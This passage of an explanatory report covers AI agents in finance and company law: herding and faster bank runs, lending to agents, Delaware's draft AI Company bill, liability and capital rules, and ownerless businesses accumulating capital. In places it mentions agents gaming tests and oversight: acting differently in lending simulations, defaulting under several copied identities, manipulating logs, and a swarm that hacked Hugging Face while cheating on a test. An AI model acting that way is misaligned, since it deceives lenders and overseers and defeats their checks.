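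Runs have also become faster without AI. Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, mostly online, and asked for another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank that morning.

The evidence on whether AI agents would act alike is mixed. In Wang's simulations, all five models that traded regularly bought the shares with the most positive news, even though they came from different companies. In Alpha Arena, however, models with identical instructions disagreed about whether to bet on rising or falling prices. In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated classic herding experiments, using language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information than people had and followed the crowd less. But they could be led to herd when herding was the best strategy and the researchers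 had explicitly told them to maximise profit.

### What central banks and regulators expect

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue that AI will make ordinary days calmer and crises worse. In their account, a financial firm seeks profit nearly all the time, but in a crisis its priority is to survive. It then chooses between staying in the market and running, which may mean selling assets, hoarding cash or refusing to lend. AI can analyse a shock quickly, and if it expects others to stay, it may buy while prices are low and steady the market. If it expects them to run, it has a strong incentive to run first. A crisis that once took days or weeks could then take minutes or hours.

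Economic theory and past crises support this scenario, but no AI-driven crisis has tested it yet. The 2007 losses and the run on Silicon Valley Bank support the claims about similar strategies and speed, but people made the important decisions in both.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described similar risks as possible future developments. If many firms relied on the same few models, a shared weakness could lead them all to misjudge a risk. The committee also said that a trading model could learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely. In a survey that the Bank and another regulator published in November 2024, British financial firms reported that only 2% of their uses of AI made decisions fully autonomously.

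The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms used AI and lacked good data. They would therefore have trouble telling whether a thousand trading agents were using one model or fifty. The International Monetary Fund found in 2024 that AI-driven exchange-traded funds changed their holdings about once a month, while comparable funds took more than a year. Some of the AI-driven funds traded even more in the turmoil of March 2020, though they were too small to have caused much of it.

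Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that central banks build their own AI systems that can query those of private firms. They also favour emergency lending that starts automatically once a market reaches a set condition, because a crisis might end before a committee could decide what to do. Automatic lending would solve the problem of speed, but agents could take more risks if they knew exactly when help would arrive.

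### What a lender must charge

A run does far more harm to agents that have borrowed than to agents that trade with their own money. Whether an agent can borrow, and at what price, depends on how likely the lender thinks a loss is.

Suppose a lender can earn a safe 4% a year on government bonds, or lend $1,000 for a year to an agent that has a 20% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing. To match the bonds, the lender needs to get back $1,040 on average. It is repaid in only 80% of cases, so it must ask for $1,040 / 0.8 = $1,300 back, an interest rate of 30%.

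Now suppose the lender can recover $500 after a default. On average, that contributes 20% of $500, or $100. The other $940 must come from the 80% of cases in which the agent repays, so the lender asks for $940 / 0.8 = $1,175, a rate of 17.5%. In general, if the safe rate is s, the chance of default is p and the lender recovers a fraction c of the sum lent, the break-even rate r satisfies

(1 − p)(1 + r) + pc = 1 + s

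| Chance of default | No recovery | Half recovered | 90% recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 15.6% | 10% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 30% | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 73.3% | 40% | 13.3% |

These rates cover only expected losses. A real lender would add its costs and something for the risk that many borrowers default together.

Raising the rate can also drive away the safest borrowers, a problem the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss analysed in 1981. A careful candle shop that earns 20% on its stock won't borrow at 30%. An agent will still borrow at that rate for a bet with an even chance of doubling the money or losing it all, because it repays only if it wins. But a borrower with a 50% chance of default would have to pay 108%, which is more than the bet can earn. If only gamblers apply at high rates, the lender does better to refuse everyone.

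AI agents can make default more likely and reduce what lenders recover. A lender that wins a court case against the candle shop can seize its stock, but an agent can empty a cryptocurrency wallet in seconds, before the lender can go to court. That loss of recovery alone could raise the break-even rate from 17.5% to 30%. An agent that copies itself could also take out ten loans under ten names, send the money to one wallet and default on all ten. Each lender would think it was taking a small risk on a different customer.

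Being able to abandon an identity also weakens the main reason to repay an unsecured loan, which is to be able to borrow again. Suppose an agent owes $10,600 on a $10,000 loan at 6%. If it defaults and starts again under a new name, lenders will charge it 30% as a newcomer, or $2,400 a year more on the same loan. Defaulting saves the agent money unless rebuilding its reputation would take more than about four and a half years. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that this problem also hurts honest newcomers, because when anyone can easily change names online, people have to be suspicious of every new name.

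There is very little evidence on how often agents would default. None of the six OpenLife agents earned enough to repay a modest loan. In Zhang and Shang's simulated worlds, some agents repaid energy loans within a day, but each had five neighbours and couldn't change its name.

### Making an agent creditworthy

Collateral is the simplest remedy. On cryptocurrency lending platforms such as Aave, a borrower locks up coins worth more than the loan, and software sells them if their value falls too far. The lender doesn't need to know whether the borrower is a person. But collateral doesn't help an agent that has no coins and needs a loan to buy its first stock of candles. The automatic sales can also add to a run.

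Escrow can help an agent with nothing to pledge. If the loan is for wax, an independent party can pay the supplier directly, so the agent never holds the money. The lender can also take its share of the agent's sales revenue before the agent receives any. Payment companies such as Square already lend to small shops this way, collecting a percentage of their card sales. The agent could avoid repayment by moving its customers to another payment system, but this is slower and easier to notice than emptying a wallet.

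Insurance shifts the loss from the lender to the insurer, but it doesn't make the borrower more likely to repay. If 20% of $1,000 loans default and nothing is recovered, the insurer must charge at least $200 a loan. It can do this safely when defaults are independent, because out of 1,000 loans about 200 will default, and almost certainly fewer than 250. If all 1,000 borrowers use the same model and one fault would ruin them all, the average loss may still be $200,000, but in a bad year the insurer has to pay $1 million. American insurers are already cautious about AI. Since January 2026 they have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies.

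Reputation works better if it is hard for an agent to start again under a new name. An agent could leave a deposit that it would lose by defaulting, or its developer could vouch for a limited number of copies and compensate lenders when one defaulted. Banks often ask the owner of a small company for a personal guarantee, which restores much of the liability that incorporation removed, but a shop without an owner has nobody to give one.

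An agent could also offer a lender information that no human borrower can. It could share a record of every sale, and its developer could let the lender run a copy of the agent through a thousand simulated loans to see how often it defaulted. The agent might recognise the simulations as a test and behave differently, but the sales records are harder to fake, particularly if they come directly from the payment company.

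### Institutions that assume people

Ordinary businesses usually borrow from banks, which have to know who their customers are. Since 2018, an American rule has required a bank opening an account for a company to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of it and one person who controls or manages it. An ownerless candle shop could say that it had no owners, but it couldn't name a person in charge. When ClawBank's agent Manfred obtained an insured bank account, the person in charge was presumably someone at the firm. A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't require this check, but it lacks most of the protection of a bank account.

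Deposit insurance is part of that protection. In the United States it covers up to $250,000 for each depositor at each bank. A company can count as a separate depositor, but not if it exists only to increase the coverage. An agent that set up 100 companies could insure $25 million at one bank only if all of them did real business, and regulators would have to decide which ones did.

Deposit insurance is meant to stop runs by removing the reason to withdraw before others do. It did little at Silicon Valley Bank, because more than 90% of the deposits were uninsured. The government then protected all the depositors, partly so that businesses could pay their staff. One of the depositors was the issuer of the stablecoin USDC, which had $3.3 billion in the bank. USDC had fallen below 90 cents over the weekend, so an agent holding it to pay for computing could have been short of money because of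 a bank it had never used.

Central banks provide a further defence by lending to banks that are sound but short of cash. The usual advice, from the nineteenth-century journalist Walter Bagehot, is to lend freely, against good security and at a high rate. An AI-run business can't normally borrow from the Federal Reserve, because the Fed's regular lending is for banks. In an emergency the Fed can lend more widely, but since 2010 it has had to do so through programmes open to many borrowers, and it can't lend to insolvent ones. An automatic programme of the kind Danielsson and Uthemann want would have to identify an insolvent agent within minutes, even if the agent had spread its debts across several identities.

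In 2020, US officials tied business rescues closely to employment. The Fed's Main Street loans for medium-sized companies were available only to businesses with most of their employees in the United States. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, the government based loans to small businesses mainly on about two and a half months of payroll, and forgave them if the business spent enough on wages. A candle shop with no owner or staff would therefore have received nothing.

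A government might still rescue such businesses to protect their lenders. In 2008 the Fed lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG because its failure would have hurt banks and savers around the world. In return, the government took almost 80% of the company's shares. An ownerless business has no shares to offer, so a rescuer would probably ask for the first claim on its future profits and the power to replace the agent, and a business that agreed to this would then have an owner.

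## Delaware's proposal for companies managed by AI

Delaware's draft bill of 2 June 2026 would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which has an AI agent as its manager and exactly one owner. From the start, the owner could replace the agent and claim the company's profits, the same powers that a rescuer of a failing business might have. The bill matters well beyond Delaware because nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

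### An agent in charge and one owner

Under the draft from the Delaware House of Representatives, the agent runs the business without routine human supervision and can commit the company to contracts. The AIC is legally separate from its owner and can hold property, owe money, and sue or be sued in its own name. The agent owns nothing, because the property belongs to the company.

The owner, which the draft calls the member, can be a person or a Delaware company, partnership or trust, but not another AIC. The member is entitled to the profits and to whatever remains when the company closes. The member can also dissolve the company at any time and change the agent's abilities or training. If the company loses its agent, the member must appoint another within 30 days and run the business itself until then. If the candle shop's founder turned the shop into an AIC, the founder would therefore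 still own it as the residual claimant and could still get rid of the agent.

Under the draft, only the member can start a case to enforce the company's rights. The agent would therefore have less power than some descriptions suggest. For example, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who principally drafted the bill, told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that agents could file lawsuits.

Many laws depend on what somebody knew or intended, which is hard to establish for software. Under the draft, a court would presume that the agent and the company know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its training. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that a prudent person would have foreseen. If the candle shop's agent emailed a rival to suggest a minimum price, the company would have trouble arguing that nobody had meant to fix prices. Fasken warns that it is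 unclear how these presumptions would work in practice. A large model can derive an enormous number of facts from its training, and a court could hardly presume that the company knew them all.

### Who gets in, and for how long

AICs would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can suspend some of its rules. A committee with ten voting members would decide who takes part: the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the state's AI Commission, four lawyers and AI specialists chosen by the governor, and two people chosen by the Secretary. Four legislators would attend without a vote. The governor appoints the Secretary of State, so the Secretary and the members chosen by the governor or the Secretary would hold seven of the ten votes, one more than the six needed to admit an applicant.

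An applicant must be a Delaware entity, not an individual. It must describe the business, the risks to customers and bystanders, and how it would close the business. It must also prove that it has enough capital, list the state rules it wants to be exempt from, and swear that it can terminate the agent. An agency can veto an exemption from any rule it enforces. The Secretary's office has ten business days to review an application, and the committee normally has 30 days from filing to decide. Nobody can appeal the committee's decision in court.

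Each test could last up to 24 months. The sandbox would run for 30 months, and the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it. A company whose test had ended would have to wind the test down within 60 days, and its owner would have to perform any continuing duties or find somebody who would. If the Secretary's office reasonably believed that a participant had broken the law or was harming residents, it could suspend the test at once and order the AIC to dissolve.

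During the trial, an AIC could do business only with other entities, so it could sell candles to a hotel chain but not to an individual. Before any dealings, it would have to disclose who owns it, when the trial will end, that its owner has limited liability, and that the state doesn't endorse it. These rules protect customers better than bystanders. If a faulty candle in the hotel burns down the house next door, the homeowner will have received no disclosure and won't have agreed to deal with the AIC.

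The draft excludes only one line of business, banking, although Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that it excludes financial services. An agent that trades shares or cryptocurrency could apply. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough" and added that he didn't believe a company would do this in the real world. The committee could refuse such an applicant, but the draft wouldn't require it to.

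The agent would have to document every action in a signed record, and the owner would have to keep business records for two years after the test. Officials could inspect them, but the public couldn't, because the draft exempts records submitted to the regulators from the state's freedom-of-information law. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test.

Two safeguards that have been described publicly are not in the June draft, so they would have to come from the committee's rules or a later version. Fasken describes limits built into the agent, which the agent must check before each action, and State Representative Krista Griffith told Delaware Public Media that a lawyer would review the logs. Fasken also mentions recent incidents in which agents manipulated logs. A signed record can still be false, because a signature only proves who made it.

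### What counts as enough capital

An AIC's owner keeps limited liability largely by keeping the company "adequately capitalized". The draft defines this with five conditions, all of which the company must meet:

- it can continue as a going concern;
- it has sufficient capital for its line of business;
- it can pay its debts as they fall due;
- its assets exceed its liabilities, including contingent ones (debts that depend on an uncertain event, such as losing a lawsuit), by more than a minimum amount;
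- its cash and short-term securities are at least equal to that minimum.

The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. Suppose it is $100,000. A candle wholesaler has assets of $300,000, including $110,000 in cash, and owes $150,000. It meets the last two conditions. If it then spends $20,000 of the cash on wax, its total assets stay the same, but its cash falls to $90,000 and it is no longer adequately capitalised. The owner must put in $10,000, and the agent can't pay the owner any profit until the company meets the test again.

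As long as the AIC was adequately capitalised when the agent acted, the owner isn't liable for the agent's acts merely because the AIC was the owner's instrument. But the owner is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, including conduct it should have known was of a prohibited kind. It is also liable if it allowed business it should have known fell outside the AIC's registered purpose. The owner can still be responsible under other laws for its own conduct, such as negligence in choosing the agent.

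The draft is least clear about what happens after a large loss. One section makes the company liable for its own debts and protects the owner from having to pay them "by way of contribution or otherwise". But another requires the owner to add whatever capital the company needs to stay adequately capitalised, and lets its creditors enforce that duty.

Suppose a company has $1 million and no debts, and then causes $50 million in harm. With a minimum of $100,000, it would need another $49.1 million to be adequately capitalised. If the injured people can make the owner pay that sum, the owner no longer has limited liability. If they can't, the duty to add capital doesn't protect creditors when they need it most. A court could reconcile the two sections by treating the duty as covering the ordinary needs of the business but not past harm. Since this choice determines who bears $49 million of the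 loss, legislators would do better to make it themselves.

### When an AIC or its owner goes bankrupt

A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC that isn't adequately capitalised, without waiting for the owner to act. The court can instead order something milder, such as giving the company time to raise money. Court action could stop an agent from gambling with its creditors' money if somebody notices the shortfall soon enough. But creditors don't see the agent's logs, so they may learn of the shortfall only when the company misses a payment.

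The owner's bankruptcy can also close a healthy AIC. A member that becomes bankrupt automatically stops being the member, and an AIC without a member must dissolve. If a parent company went bankrupt after losing money on property, its profitable candle business would have to close too, unless somebody bought the business as a whole. Closing it would destroy some value, but the rule also prevents an agent from operating without an owner.

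An AIC winds up much as an ordinary company does, paying its creditors before its owner. The agent can keep trading for a reasonable time if that makes the assets worth more. Known creditors get at least 120 days to submit claims. Other creditors can have up to three years after the company publishes a newspaper notice. If the company has already given the remaining assets to the owner, creditors can recover up to the amount the owner received after dissolution.

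### The judgment-proof problem

Somebody who can't pay a court judgment in full is judgment-proof. In a 1986 analysis, the economist Steven Shavell found that a person or company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it.

If a company with $1 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million in harm, the expected harm is $500,000 a year. A precaution that costs $100,000 a year and halves the risk would prevent $250,000 of that expected harm each year, so it is clearly worth buying.

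But the company can lose only the $1 million it has, so its expected payment is 1% of that, or $10,000. Halving the risk would save it only $5,000, so it doesn't spend $100,000 on the precaution.

Human owners of small companies face the same incentives, and an AI agent doesn't have to be malicious or badly designed to follow them. An agent that perfectly maximised its owner's profit would skip the precaution. An agent that had to support itself financially would have even less choice, because it might need the $100,000 to pay for computing.

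A minimum capital requirement helps only if it is large. The precaution reduces the annual chance of a disaster by half a percentage point, so each year it saves the company, on average, 0.5% of what it stands to lose. With $5 million at stake, the company saves $25,000 a year, which is less than the precaution's annual cost of $100,000, so it still doesn't buy the precaution. It breaks even at $20 million, but the victims of a disaster would still receive only $20 million of the $50 million they lost.

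Under Delaware's rules, the minimum would have to be held in cash or short-term securities. If the owner could earn four percentage points more by investing $20 million elsewhere, the requirement would cost the owner $800,000 a year to encourage a precaution with a net benefit of $150,000. Part of the extra return is a reward for taking risk, so not all of the $800,000 is a loss to society. But the requirement would keep out nearly every small business, including many whose risks were trivial. Shavell made a similar objection in 2005, when he compared minimum assets with compulsory insurance.

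Insurance works better if the insurer can see what the company does. An insurer covering the full $50 million would charge at least $500,000 a year without the precaution and $250,000 with it. The company would then spend $100,000 on the precaution to save $250,000 in premiums. If the company couldn't afford both the lower premium and the precaution, that would be some evidence that the business wasn't worth its risks.

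But if the insurer can't tell whether the precaution is in place, the premium is the same either way. The company then has even less reason to buy the precaution than it did without insurance, because it no longer expects to lose its own $1 million. An agent's logs could help the insurer check, provided that the agent couldn't falsify them.

Delaware's draft allows AICs to buy insurance but doesn't require it. Requiring it might amount to banning AICs, because insurers are withdrawing from the market for AI cover. By mid-2026, 2,369 filings that excluded generative AI from insurance cover were in force across 49 states, according to RSE Magazine's *Delaware*.

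The third remedy is to make the owner pay what the company can't. An owner with $60 million would save the full $250,000 by buying the precaution. An owner with only $3 million outside the company has $4 million at stake, so it would save only $20,000 and wouldn't buy the precaution.

| Rule | Yearly saving from the $100,000 precaution | Does the company buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule, $1 million in the company | $5,000 | No |
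| Minimum capital of $5 million | $25,000 | No |
| Minimum capital of $20 million | $100,000 | Breaks even |
| Full insurance, insurer can check | $250,000 | Yes |
| Full insurance, insurer can't check | $0 | No |
| Owner liable, with $3 million more | $20,000 | No |
| Owner liable, with $60 million more | $250,000 | Yes |

Owner liability is also easy to avoid if the owner is a company. A wealthy corporation could set up a limited liability company with little money and make that the AIC's member. Injured people could then claim against the member but recover almost nothing. Delaware's committee could catch this at admission, because the applicant must also prove that it is adequately capitalised.

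The committee can attach conditions to its approval, so a simpler option is to require the $100,000 precaution directly. That would work regardless of how much the company or its owner could afford to lose. But the committee would have to find out about the precaution in the month or two it has to decide, and nobody has run this kind of business before.

Fasken asks whether some lines of business should have higher capital requirements, compulsory insurance or a guarantee from a parent company. The example suggests that the answer should depend on the worst harm a business could plausibly cause. An agent that writes marketing copy may need only modest capital, but a minimum low enough to attract applicants would cover very little of the harm that an agent controlling chemicals could cause.

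### The case for the bill

The best-known statement of the supporters' case is *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), by John Nay, the head of the legal AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that autonomous commerce is already possible and that prohibition would fail. A registered company would give injured people "a defined target" for their claims and give officials records of what the agent had done. If no American state offered a lawful home, they say, the business would move offshore or to anonymous networks that no court can reach.

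Having a defined party to sue is useful when it is otherwise unclear who is responsible. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, told Spotlight Delaware that agents already make transactions with no clear party to hold accountable when they go wrong. But people can also sue an ordinary company. Anyone with a claim against Luna's shop, for example, can sue Andon Labs. The AIC adds something only if it brings in agents that would otherwise have no company behind them, or if it makes the company's acts easier to prove, which the presumptions about knowledge and intent could do.

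The argument about activity moving offshore has a similar weakness. A developer who wants to avoid the courts can already give an agent a cryptocurrency wallet and tell nobody, so they have no reason to apply to a committee, prove their capital and hand over their records. The AIC would mostly attract businesses that were already willing to obey the law. It might keep them from moving to a foreign country with looser rules, but neither Nay nor Patibanda-Sanchez names a business that is considering such a move.

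The strongest argument for a trial is that officials could inspect every transaction, which would give them better evidence about AI-run businesses than the operators' unaudited figures. The trial's value to everyone else would depend on how much the committee published.

The draft is also stricter than ordinary company law in some respects. The owner of a standard Delaware LLC can usually have an AI agent run it today without applying to anyone, meeting a capital minimum or promising to add money later. This may weaken the criticism that the AIC is a generous liability shield. But if the AIC is stricter, companies need another reason to choose it, such as an exemption from a licensing rule.

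### The case against it

Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to join the sandbox would be to test an autonomous company with a liability shield. Patibanda-Sanchez disputes that the purpose is to avoid liability. In remarks quoted by WHYY, she said the state was trying to define who would be liable.

State Representative Frank Burns expects the protection to encourage riskier models, Delaware Public Media reports. Limited liability already makes risky bets attractive to owners, and this is the same judgment-proof problem applied to their choice of agent. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, predicted "an overly generous liability shield" with no good policy reason, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*.

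Critics also point out that an agent can't fear prison, disgrace or the loss of its career. Fasken summarises this objection and adds that human managers have consciences and professional duties. In the $50 million example, a human manager who could go to prison over a disaster may spend $100,000 of the company's money on the precaution, even though it saves the company only $5,000. An AI agent has no such reason to buy it, so an AIC may need stronger financial incentives than an ordinary company with the same assets.

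The owner can partly replace the missing manager as someone to hold criminally responsible. Criminal law applies to sandbox participants, and prosecutors can charge the people who control the owner for their own crimes. But the more those people leave the business to the agent, the harder it is to show that they knew about any particular danger.

Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, from companies that have their legal home there. Patibanda-Sanchez said at a meeting in June that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". At the draft's annual tax of $1,000, Delaware would need 20,000 AICs to raise that income by 1%, so the extra revenue would be small for years. Keeping its lead over Texas and Nevada, which are competing for its companies, may matter more.

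Nay has a more direct interest. He co-wrote the article that announced the plan, and his firm leads the public-private partnership developing the framework for companies that use it. His co-author is the official who would run the sandbox, as The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out. Delaware Public Media found that the state paid Norm Ai's legal entity $10,000 for consulting in September, and that Nay isn't a member of the subcommittee. The subcommittee's chair, Callahan, runs an AI consultancy with another member.

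The supporters' arguments may still be right, but the people who promote the AIC have an incentive to keep the capital minimum low, which is a reason to want an independent person to set it. The draft gives that job to the Secretary of State.

### Where the bill stands

The proposal began with a resolution that Governor Matt Meyer signed in July 2025. According to the State of Delaware's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*, the AI Commission was to draft legislation by January 2026. The draft appeared five months late. By then the investor Mark Cuban had called on a state to let anyone form a company with an AI agent and stablecoins, and Meyer had replied "On it!"

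Security incidents over the summer made political support harder to win. In July, a swarm of agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. State Senator Stephanie Hansen, who had supported the 2025 resolution, told WHYY that such incidents gave her pause. Callahan answered that a legal sandbox is different from the sealed computer systems the agents had escaped, just as a fire code is different from a firewall. That distinction is correct, but the legal sandbox depends on owners being able to stop their agents, and the incidents are evidence about whether they can.

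TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer on 26 October. Comer feared the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. He also raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which businesses shape rules to keep competitors out. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that his requests, due by 9 November, included communications with consultants since January 2025 and the state's internal AI chat logs. Meyer dismissed the letter's timing, a few days before an election, and said the state would wait for "the political winds" to die down.

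The inquiry may not last, because Comer will lose the chair in January after Democrats won the House in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new majority has promised more oversight of AI companies in general and could take up the same questions.

At the end of October, the full AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature. Nobody had introduced it by 19 November, when Quinn described its status. Legislators could consider it when they return in January 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it needs votes from three-fifths of each chamber, or 25 of the 41 representatives and 13 of the 21 senators.

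### A company with no members

Delaware's draft requires the company to have an owner, but the law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that existing American law might already allow a company without one. A founder would set up an ordinary LLC whose operating agreement (the contract that governs it) requires it to do whatever a piece of software decides. The founder would then give the company some money and withdraw as its only member, leaving the software in control of a legal entity that can own property and make contracts.

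Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argued that an operating agreement could let the company continue without members, because the model statute that many states have copied lists the rules an agreement can't change, and the 90-day rule isn't on the list. He also suggested having two companies own each other, so that each has a member but no person owns either.

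Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied in 2018 that this reading of the statutes was mistaken and that courts would be unlikely to accept it. Legislators wrote these laws for businesses with owners, and a judge can consider that purpose when interpreting an ambiguous rule. The law professor Lynn LoPucki thought the method could work and was worried by it. He argued that such entities would appeal to criminals, because nobody behind them could be punished, and that states competing for company fees would be slow to ban them.

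No reported court decision has settled the question. Nay took a position close to Bayern's in a 2023 essay in *Science*, which he now cites as background to the AIC. Delaware is a poor place to try the method because, under its LLC law, a company without members dissolves unless the last member's representative continues it.

In the $50 million example, a memberless company is the hardest case. It has no owner who could be held liable or add capital, and nobody who could appoint a new agent if the first one proved dangerous. Minimum capital and insurance could still work, but the agent would have to arrange both itself. If it let the insurance lapse, the state could fine only the company, which might have no money left.

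### A company for every agent, with an owner behind it

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from a different problem, which is that a court has to work out which AI agent caused harm, and for whom it was acting, before it can hold anyone responsible. The agent may be one of many temporary copies, some based on different companies' models, and most of them may no longer exist.

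Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Like an AIC, it is a legal entity that AI runs and people own. It also has a secure digital certificate, which an AI needs to make contracts or spend money on the company's behalf. The managing agent can give other agents narrower permissions, such as the power to buy wax but not to borrow. Every valid transaction could be traced to an identifiable owner, so an agent would have trouble taking out loans under several names unless it could find a different owner for each.

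Arbel and colleagues don't expect owners to control everything their agents do, so they want the law to influence the agents directly. An agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and an A-corp that pays damages has less of both. The agents in charge would therefore take precautions even if they cared nothing about the law. They would also be careful about which other agents they trusted with the company's money.

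The proposal also relies on market selection to shape how agents organise themselves. An A-corp that gives power to agents with conflicting goals will waste its resources, lose to competitors, and "die" when it runs out of money and computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to be companies that pursue consistent goals and respond sensibly to legal penalties.

This kind of selection removes wasteful companies more reliably than harmful ones, because damages deter an A-corp only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose 1,000 A-corps each have $1 million and face the 1% risk of causing $50 million in harm. If they all skip the precaution, about 818 will still be running after 20 years, and each will have saved $2 million. If they all buy it, about 905 will survive, without the extra $2 million. New owners who copied the richest survivors would therefore copy those that skipped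 the precaution.

Owner liability could close some of the gap. Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold owners liable for harm the owners could reasonably have prevented. An owner who refused to spend $100,000 to prevent $250,000 in expected harm would probably be liable, but again only a wealthy owner could pay the damages.

The A-corp is an academic proposal, with no sandbox or draft statute of its own. Its inventors think voluntary adoption would not be enough and discuss making it compulsory. Two of them, Salib and Goldstein, also defend property rights for AI systems as a way to prevent conflict between AI and people. The case for the A-corp doesn't depend on that argument, because its agents would control property that people own.

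### Ohio's opposite approach

Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them legal personhood, and bar them from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. The owner or user of an AI system would be responsible for the harm it caused, and a developer could also be liable for a defective product. Idaho and Utah have passed shorter laws that rule out legal personhood for AI.

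The ban on property would hardly affect an AIC, because the company owns the assets and the agent only manages them, but the ban on AI managers would forbid that arrangement. It could also cause a dispute between states, because courts normally treat who may manage a company as an internal matter for its home state. If a Delaware AIC signed a contract with an Ohio hotel, an Ohio court would have to choose between Delaware's law and Ohio's ban.

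Ohio's bill makes an owner or user responsible, which gives injured people somebody to sue but doesn't ensure that this person can pay. If the owner of the agent in the $50 million example is an ordinary Ohio company with $1 million, the precaution still saves it only $5,000. A ban on AI managers would put a human who might fear prison back in charge, but it would also give up whatever an autonomous business could have done better or more cheaply. A company could also formally comply with the ban by appointing a person who approved everything the agent suggested.

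The bill went to the Ohio House's technology committee in 2025. If it hasn't passed when the legislative session ends on 31 December 2026, it will lapse. Its supporters would then have to introduce it again in 2027, when Delaware's legislators could be starting on their own bill.

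## Who would own the capital in the long run

If a state accepted the memberless company that Bayern described, nobody could draw its profit, and its agent could reinvest all of it. Capital that nobody spends grows faster than capital that people live on, so the gap between the two would be small after a few years but could be large after several generations.

### A business that never pays anyone

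Suppose ownerless businesses hold 1% of all capital and earn 7% a year on it. Households hold the other 99% and also earn 7%, but they spend enough that their capital grows by only 3%. For every $100 of capital, a household earns $7 and spends $4, while an ownerless business earns $7 and keeps it. After t years, the ratio of ownerless to household capital is

(1/99) × (1.07/1.03)ᵗ

This reaches 1 after about 121 years, when each side holds half. If the ownerless businesses earn 15%, it takes about 42 years.

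| Year | Ownerless share, earning 7% | Ownerless share, earning 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 25 | 2.6% | 14% |
| 50 | 6.4% | 71% |
| 100 | 31% | Over 99% |
| 200 | 95% | Over 99% |

In this projection, households' capital grows 3% a year and is about 36 times larger after 121 years. Their share of total capital still falls, which matters if they have to compete with ownerless businesses for land or political influence.

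One per cent is also a very large starting share. The world's capital is worth hundreds of trillions of dollars, and the OpenLife agents started with $600. If the world had $500 trillion of capital, a single business starting with $1 million and growing at 7% a year would need more than 500 years to own half of the world's capital.

Taxes, theft and failure would slow the growth further. If they cost ownerless businesses 2% of their capital each year, those businesses' share of all capital takes about 239 years to reach half. If they cost 4%, the share never rises above 1%. A business with nobody watching it could easily lose that much, given how readily customers talked Claudius into discounts. But a failure doesn't always return capital to people. If another ownerless business buys the failed one's equipment at a third of its replacement cost, the equipment stays out of human ownership.

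Returns may also fall as capital accumulates, because each new machine usually adds less than the one before, but this makes less difference than one might expect. If everyone's return falls to 4% and households keep spending $4 a year for every $100 of capital they own, their capital stops growing and ownerless businesses reach half of all capital in about 117 years. If households cut their spending in line with their returns, it takes about 207 years.

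The most important omission is that people can reinvest too. A billionaire may be unable to spend 4% of a fortune each year, and a family that lives on its wages can leave its savings invested. If people with 9% of all capital reinvest everything at 7%, their capital grows as fast as that of the ownerless businesses, whose share can never exceed 10%. Everyone else's share would still shrink, but most of what they lost would go to the people who reinvest.

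### Which investors survive

The projection assumes that each group's behaviour and returns never change. In a real market, investors trade with each other, and some take wealth from others by judging the future better. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley have worked out which investors last. Their 2006 paper, *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, examines the claim that markets favour traders with more accurate beliefs.

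Their clearest results are for complete markets, in which investors can bet separately on every possible event. The candle shop could buy a contract that paid out only if the price of wax doubled next month, for example. In a simple version, set out by Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, each investor has a survival index:

survival index = ln β − error in beliefs

Here β measures patience. An investor with a β of 0.95 values consumption next year at 95% of the same consumption today. The error is zero if the investor's beliefs are correct. For an event with a true probability of p that the investor believes to be q, it is

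p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually has almost nothing. Suppose three investors bet on a fair coin:

| Investor | β | Believed chance of heads | Error | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but less patient | 0.95 | 50% | 0 | −0.051 |
| Patient and slightly wrong | 0.98 | 60% | 0.020 | −0.041 |
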